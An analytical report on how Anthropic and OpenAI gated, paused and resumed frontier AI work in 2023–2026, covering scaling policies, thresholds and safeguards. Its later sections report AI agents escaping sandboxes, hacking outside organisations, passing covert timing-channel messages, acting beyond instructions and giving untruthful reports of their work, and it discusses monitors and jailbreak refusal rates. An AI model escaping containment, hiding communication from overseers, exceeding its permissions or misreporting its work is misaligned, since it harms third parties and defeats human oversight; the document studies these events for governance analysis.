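The closest match in biology to frontier AI development is privately funded research, which the US government has barely controlled. In 2014 it could only ask such researchers to stop voluntarily. The policy of July 2026 states that ending all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new law. The DNA-screening rules bind only federally funded researchers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress must extend them. Even for federally funded researchers, the rules have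 a gap, because sellers need to screen only sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the units of DNA). The biologist Kevin Esvelt, quoted by 王, warned that a terrorist could order shorter pieces from several sellers and join them.

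## Anthropic's scaling policy and its pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, matches safeguards for AI models to their estimated risk, much as biologists at Asilomar did for experiments. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea it took from the biosafety standards of American laboratories, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic wrote it, judges most compliance questions itself, and published eight further versions between October 2024 and July 2026.

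### How the first version worked

Anthropic (2026) later described the principle of the first policy as "if-then" commitments. It worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic named abilities that would make its existing safeguards inadequate, such as enough knowledge of biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon. These were the capability thresholds.
2. It assigned safeguards to each level. ASL-2 suited a model that could give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. ASL-3, with stricter protection against misuse and theft, was for a model that could significantly help a person with basic technical training.
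3. It tested its models whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing that goes into a model, adjusted upwards for better training methods. The three-month rule was there to catch gains from post-training.
4. If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would stop training or deploying it until they were.

A model can become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The tests were meant to give warning while a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the amount needed to reach the threshold.

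The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of *D*, so the tests should trigger a warning from *D*/6 upwards. In the worst case, the model passes a test just below *D*/6. Anthropic tests it again after a fourfold increase, at about 2*D*/3, and the warning still comes before the model becomes dangerous. With only a threefold buffer, the model could pass a test just below *D*/3 and reach about 4*D*/3 before the next one, well past the danger point.

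The policy set a capability gate that applied during training as well as before release, similar to the tests Amodei had asked the Senate to require two months earlier. A halt under the policy would have had no end date. At the highest levels, it would also have had no clear condition for ending, because Anthropic left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

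### What Anthropic loosened, and why

Anthropic's (2026) public page of updates to the policy includes the results of a review after the first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, the testers had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

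It published version 2.0 in October 2024, with these changes among others:

| Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at least every three months | Tests after six months of post-training improvements | Teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones |
| A sixfold buffer before each threshold | Informal estimates of what further scaling would add | Nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence |
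| Tests fixed in advance | A reasoned case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests could miss new dangers, or be too cautious |
| An early ability to copy itself and survive on its own triggers stronger safeguards | The same ability triggers more testing and faster preparation | Such a model would not yet need ASL-3 |

The reasons are believable. Nobody can enforce a sixfold margin that no test can measure, and a rushed test may well be worse than a late one. But outsiders could check the old rules more easily. They could see that a test was three days late, but whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold is open to dispute, and in practice Anthropic decided it itself.

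Anthropic made two further changes in 2025. In March it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. The company argued that a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets any user bypass a model's restrictions, was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

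### The gate in use

The gate briefly delayed a release in February 2025. Shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due to go on sale, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that it might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, Infobae reports. A capability gate is supposed to work this way, holding back a release until tests resolve the concern. But the result was the one the company wanted, so the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the tests had confirmed the team's fears.

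Three months later Anthropic could not give the same answer for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the biological threshold, but it couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous material. The safeguards were ready, so there was no long halt. Anthropic says they were built in time because the policy made staff treat them as a requirement for launching a model.

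Anthropic found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the biological tests the company could run quickly and easily, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but few were persuaded when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one.

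In June 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether a new model, Mythos 5, had crossed a higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company wrote in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and tests, that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had reworded that threshold two weeks earlier. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the wording of 26 May, the model must be able to replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.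 The new wording also lowers the required damage to a level comparable to that of COVID-19.

Anthropic said that the new wording tracked the real threat better. It lowered the threshold for the scale of damage and raised it for the amount of help. Mythos 5, as Anthropic described it, seems to meet the old test for help, but not necessarily the one for damage. Crossing the threshold no longer required a halt. Anthropic had planned only to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying ways people might make such weapons, and share what it learned with policymakers.

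### Version 3.0 and the end of the general promise

Anthropic rewrote its whole scaling policy on 24 February 2026. Until then, it had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, it separated what every developer should do at each threshold from what it planned to do itself, and wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

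Its main argument was that pausing is a collective action problem, because the risk to the public depends on what all frontier developers do. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on without any, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that paused loses its ability to do safety research, and the world may end up less safe than if that company had continued. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

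Anthropic gave two further reasons. The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to make the other companies stop. And the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND, an American research institute, had found that protecting a model against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

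The collective-action argument works best for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make a weapon, one company protects few people by withholding a similar model. The argument is weaker for accidents inside a company. A model that sabotages its developer's research, or escapes, does harm whatever rivals are doing, and reckless rivals only add to the number of possible accidents. If every developer accepts the argument, none stops, which is why the Future of Life Institute had wanted a joint pause. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about the long run, and said the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

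People also disagree about what a company achieves by staying in front. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy the leader's good practices to attract staff and customers, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that this draws Anthropic's rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards he calls "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a company that stops gives up less influence for good than Anthropic thinks.

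Version 2's promise to halt had an exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, provided it acknowledged the overall level of risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 changed the default in February 2026. Anthropic previously had to halt unless it could point to such a developer, but now it has to halt only if it has good evidence about its rivals.

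### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

A developer that must stop once it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it. This incentive can matter even if everyone is honest. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for biology, the people weighing it know that declaring the threshold crossed would delay the company's work by months.

Anthropic's conduct with Opus 4 counts against the worry, because the company adopted ASL-3 without proof that the model required it. But the safeguards were ready by then, and Anthropic says their cost was reasonable. The threshold for automating AI research was a harder case. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. The company added that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective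 than it would like.

If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which covers much of the same material. That was a sensible way to handle an unclear result, since the public got the analysis without anyone having to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. This approach would not have worked for a threshold that required a halt, because a company can't partly halt a release to reflect its doubts.

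Version 3.0 reduced the incentive by making it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, since the admission will now rarely oblige the company to stop. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it says whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds and whether the benefits justify the risks. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

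The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They may argue that a model adds little to the risk because rivals' models are already dangerous. If that argument is a major reason for going ahead, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers models that have crossed the AI-research threshold and its public version omits important information.

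### When Anthropic must still delay

The remaining commitments are in an appendix to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It covers three situations:

1. **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it has one, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
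2. **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does.
3. **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's measure is a significant improvement on its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to catch up, but need not delay.

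Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. At double speed, one year brings two ordinary years of progress. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, which multiplies effective compute by 9, so a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

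Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, adding that a steady pace does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. This resembles the second case but doesn't establish it, because Anthropic's definition covers all of a model's abilities, not only well-specified tasks, and compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly to research.

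Anthropic would often be free to continue even with a highly capable model. If three companies reached this level within a few months of one another and one of them was careless, neither commitment would require Anthropic to delay. It wouldn't be clearly ahead, as the first requires, and not all its competitors would be safe, as the second requires. This seems the most likely outcome, given Amodei's remark that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Uncertainty also favours continuing, because both commitments depend on clear or strong evidence about rivals' secret work, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

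The first commitment resembles the "surgical pause" that Astral Codex Ten described, in which a leading developer uses its lead to work on safety. It is a capability gate in that Anthropic may resume when it can show that the risk is contained. But Anthropic may also resume when a rival catches up, even if its own model is no safer.

Outside these situations, Anthropic has said it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. In April 2026, it added to the policy that it remains free to pause. All the halts it announced later that year seem to have been uses of this freedom rather than required delays.

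### The incidents of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. Staff found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency reported that the models responsible were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, and that the cybersecurity tests, which dated back to April, had a faulty set-up. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

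A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

An accident prompted these halts, not a capability threshold or a scheduled date. A gate before release would not have prevented the accident, because the models did the damage while evaluators were still testing their capabilities. Halting the evaluations made sense, but any gate that relied on them lost a source of new evidence. Until they resumed, Anthropic had to judge new models' hacking abilities from older evidence or its own internal tests.

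### Models that Anthropic kept off the market

Anthropic's longest known delay became public long after it began. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, defending the company's record in October, said it had held Mythos back for four months for safety. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, dates the delay from February to June and quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

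If so, the company gave up more in this unannounced delay than in the much publicised one of November, and did so in the months just after it dropped its general promise to halt. That supports Anthropic's claim that it would still pause when it saw a reason to. But the evidence is Amodei's own statement, much like Altman's account of the six months before GPT-4, and outsiders could not have objected if he had released Mythos in March.

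At the end of November Amodei announced another hold, on the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says it covers some of the company's models and will last until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. The hold is a capability gate, and Anthropic itself judges whether the standard has been met. Recent models were still available, since the company had released updated versions of its top models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

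### The six-week delay

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, a halt that made headlines on 30 November 2026. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Smaller-scale research continued.

Anthropic planned specific work for the pause. Business Today reports that it had already moved dozens of people from teams that train and run models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was raising the number to well over 100. It was setting up restricted computing environments to make the most sensitive model weights harder to steal, replacing outside software with its own, and reviewing training data to improve alignment. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Altman's 2023 objection, that nobody knew what developers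 would do when the six months ran out, largely does not apply to a pause with such a work plan.

WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models. These fractions assume that a delay in pretraining delays everything else by the same amount.

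Postponing the training run from November to January probably won't delay dangerous capabilities much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from his research group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate a median delay of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The same model gave a larger effect for Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. According to the model, keeping to that rule while AI was accelerating its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

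Lifland estimated how much the delay slows AI down, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before the next run. A pause that sets capabilities back two days could still be worthwhile if it makes the finished model much harder to steal. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on what the staff achieve by January, which Lifland did not try to forecast.

Tech Trenches raised a more basic problem. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The one piece of supporting evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believed that something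 in the schedule had changed. The filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public.

The commercial cost of the delay is hard to determine. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The held-back releases may have cost more, since Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

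The postponement is closer to a timed pause than to a gate. No model crossed a threshold to start it, and the run begins in January unless Anthropic decides otherwise. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition for restarting, which is satisfactory "safety and security progress by January". This condition is loose. The delay would be a proper gate if Anthropic had defined satisfactory progress and let someone else check it.

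Anthropic paused alone nine months after arguing that a company that pauses while others continue may leave the world less safe. The two positions are compatible if the danger of pausing alone grows with the length of the pause. A company that pauses for six weeks loses a known and tolerable part of its lead, but one that waits at a gate could lose all of it, because the required safeguards may be impossible to build. A company facing competition therefore has a reason to prefer a timed pause, even an extendable one, to a strict gate. This may explain why Anthropic adopted a timed pause within a year of abandoning a strict gate.

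Amodei did make one open-ended promise in November, writing that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attached no threshold, test or outside judge to this promise. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thought the company would notice in time that it was wrong, or would then stop.

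## OpenAI's risk thresholds and the Astra models

OpenAI still makes the kind of general promise that Anthropic gave up in February 2026. Under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, it will not release a model above a stated level of danger without adequate safeguards, with one exception for reckless rivals. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI released a model it had placed at the framework's highest level, cancelled the release of another for reasons the framework does not cover, and halted parts of its training several times.

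### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI released the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. Staff scored each model's risk twice on a scale from low to critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. In April 2025 the company replaced the two scores with two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

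The 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, tracks a risk if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model could amplify existing routes to such harm, and a Critical one could open routes that did not exist before. Three risks qualify for tracking:

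| Tracked risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and writes working attacks on them without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
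| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* names other dangers that the company studies but doesn't yet track, including models that copy themselves, undermine safeguards or deliberately do badly on tests. OpenAI handles persuasion under other policies, although Altman had suggested it to the Senate as a possible threshold for licensing.

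A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls strict enough for that level.

The thresholds are fairly precise, but the standard for safeguards gives no figure for how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimized, so a great deal depends on the people who decide, all of whom belong to OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision, which the board can reverse. A board committee oversees the process.

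The exception applies when another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that risk, provided that it:

- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did;
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

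The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks because, as Anthropic reasoned when it dropped its own promise, a second unguarded model may add little to the danger from the first. But OpenAI has to announce any change, so outsiders would at least know it had used the exception.

The 2025 version still seems to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

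### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It published this warning the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), without waiting for proof that Astra had reached that level. Anthropic had likewise added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had proof that the model required them.

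OpenAI continued some work on Astra but expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, where it had previously monitored only certain kinds of use. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, pending their move to more isolated computing environments. Safety and alignment work had priority in the move.

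On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) first reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

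Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. These results fit the first half of the Critical definition quite closely, although the definition refers to "many" critical systems and these tests covered only one browser and one operating system.

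OpenAI said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had been working on them since at least the warning of 7 August, so the timing isn't suspicious in itself. But outsiders had no time to examine the finding before OpenAI announced its decision, and OpenAI said it would publish fuller test results only at launch.

The safeguards addressed both malicious users and unauthorised attacks by the model itself. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to get around its restrictions on cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be over 99 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, so the calculation only illustrates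 why refusals alone would not have been enough. OpenAI also used classifiers and watched suspicious accounts.

To test the second danger, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that British government testers found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised simulated attacks.

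The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to offer them next to customers of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for people who defend computer systems. It justified the release by citing the strength of these safeguards and did not invoke the exception for rivals.

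Crossing the highest threshold therefore changed the terms of Astra's release but did not prevent it. This is how the framework is meant to work, since it requires safeguards for Critical models rather than banning them. The 2023 version might well have led to the same result, because OpenAI could have scored Astra as medium after counting its safeguards. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it did not say when it would otherwise have released the model, so it is unclear how long a delay the threshold caused.

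On 5 November OpenAI released a second model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, which it had built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it went to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun to release fixes. Customers pay for the model's dangerous ability, so a rule that kept every Critical model off the market would also have kept this one from the people who fix software. How safe the release is depends on how well OpenAI vets its customers and on whether anyone steals the model.

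### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests. The model's reports to users about what it had and hadn't done were not always truthful. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work.

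None of these faults is a tracked risk under the Preparedness Framework, which covers what a model can do. Under that policy, GPT-6 Astra's abilities were the more dangerous finding, but OpenAI released the model because it believed its safeguards could control them. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest and obedient than its predecessor. That decision was still a safety gate, because the model failed OpenAI's standard of behaviour. But the company has not published the threshold for passing, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

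Jain described a trade-off with "model laziness", in which a model gives up when a task gets difficult. Training a model to be more persistent can also make it push on when it should stop and ask. The model's commercial value was thus connected to the fault that kept it off the market. Still, Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman described the cancellation on CNBC as normal business and said the model would not have been good for users. If customers would have disliked a model that misled them, OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to cancel it, which makes the case weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that was dangerous but popular.

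OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for further rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It could therefore withhold the release and still use the results of pretraining, its most expensive stage of work. Mowshowitz welcomed the decision and suggested that Anthropic, which then had the stronger models, respond by holding back its own top models until about the end of the year unless a rival caught up. By November, OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Sol, another model of the same generation, among its latest models, but was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

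### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's training halts began with an accident in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI was running the test on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. It had switched off their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents used a software flaw to get onto the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

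The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were the likely attackers. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than steal the answers.

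The Preparedness Framework did little to prevent the break-in. It requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and Astra, the first model to receive that rating, was not among the models involved. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it used for released models would have prevented the break-in. If so, customers were using these models with stronger safeguards than OpenAI's own testers were. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

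### The summer halts

OpenAI's first response was to stop using frontier models in its research systems for any work that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then let each kind of work resume once staff judged it safe.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Staff used the time to strengthen the research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Because OpenAI announced the length only after the pause ended, it is unclear whether this was a timed pause or one set to end when the work was finished.

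On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, would remain on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The company restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

Besides the lost weeks, OpenAI's new protections require extra computing for monitoring, equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack alone had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing.

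### The September halt

On 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped again. It was supposed to be training offline, but it used a faulty setting in DNS, the system that turns website names into internet addresses, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Either this alert did not have top priority, or the response took much longer than it should have.

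OpenAI then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. It announced this on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

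Staff prepared for the restart by having teams of AI agents attack OpenAI's research systems. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they also escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to contain them, and found a way to pass messages to one another by timing how fast a processor loaded data. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

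IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of the halt as 11 days, which matches a start on 20 September. The halt lasted six days counting from its announcement. OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had restarted, so for three weeks the public could not have known the halt was over.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length stated in advance | Exit condition | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
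| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | The Hugging Face break-in | None published | None published; staff strengthened security and monitoring | Two weeks |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | None | More evidence of alignment, and new security requirements in place | Start not published; ended 28 August |
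| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | None | Each piece of work had to meet the rules | From 7 August; varied, with much still on hold on 18 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | The escape of 20 September | None | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days |

OpenAI did not announce an end date for any of these halts and decided for itself when each should end. At least the September halt was shorter than the six-week minimum Anthropic later set for its delay. A halt with no fixed length can be very short if the developer knows what to fix and has plenty of staff and computing power to do it. It can also be too short if the developer overlooks something. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August after tightening security, and the next escape came 23 days later.

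### What changed after the restart

OpenAI has restarted training its frontier models, now without access to the live internet. Agents that need to practise browsing use a stored copy of web pages instead. This restriction will last until improvements in the safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that OpenAI did not say what those improvements would be.

In November the company introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and the stop. Control Room will shorten whatever part of that delay staff spent shutting the run down, but not the time people take to decide.

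*Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the fullest account of OpenAI's current rules. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be sure that a new model is aligned. Alignment and other controls matter more later, when the model has wider access. These rules come closer than the Preparedness Framework to covering accidents like the one in July, since a model must pass a review before employees use it even if it hasn't reached Critical.

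### Safety cases before training continues

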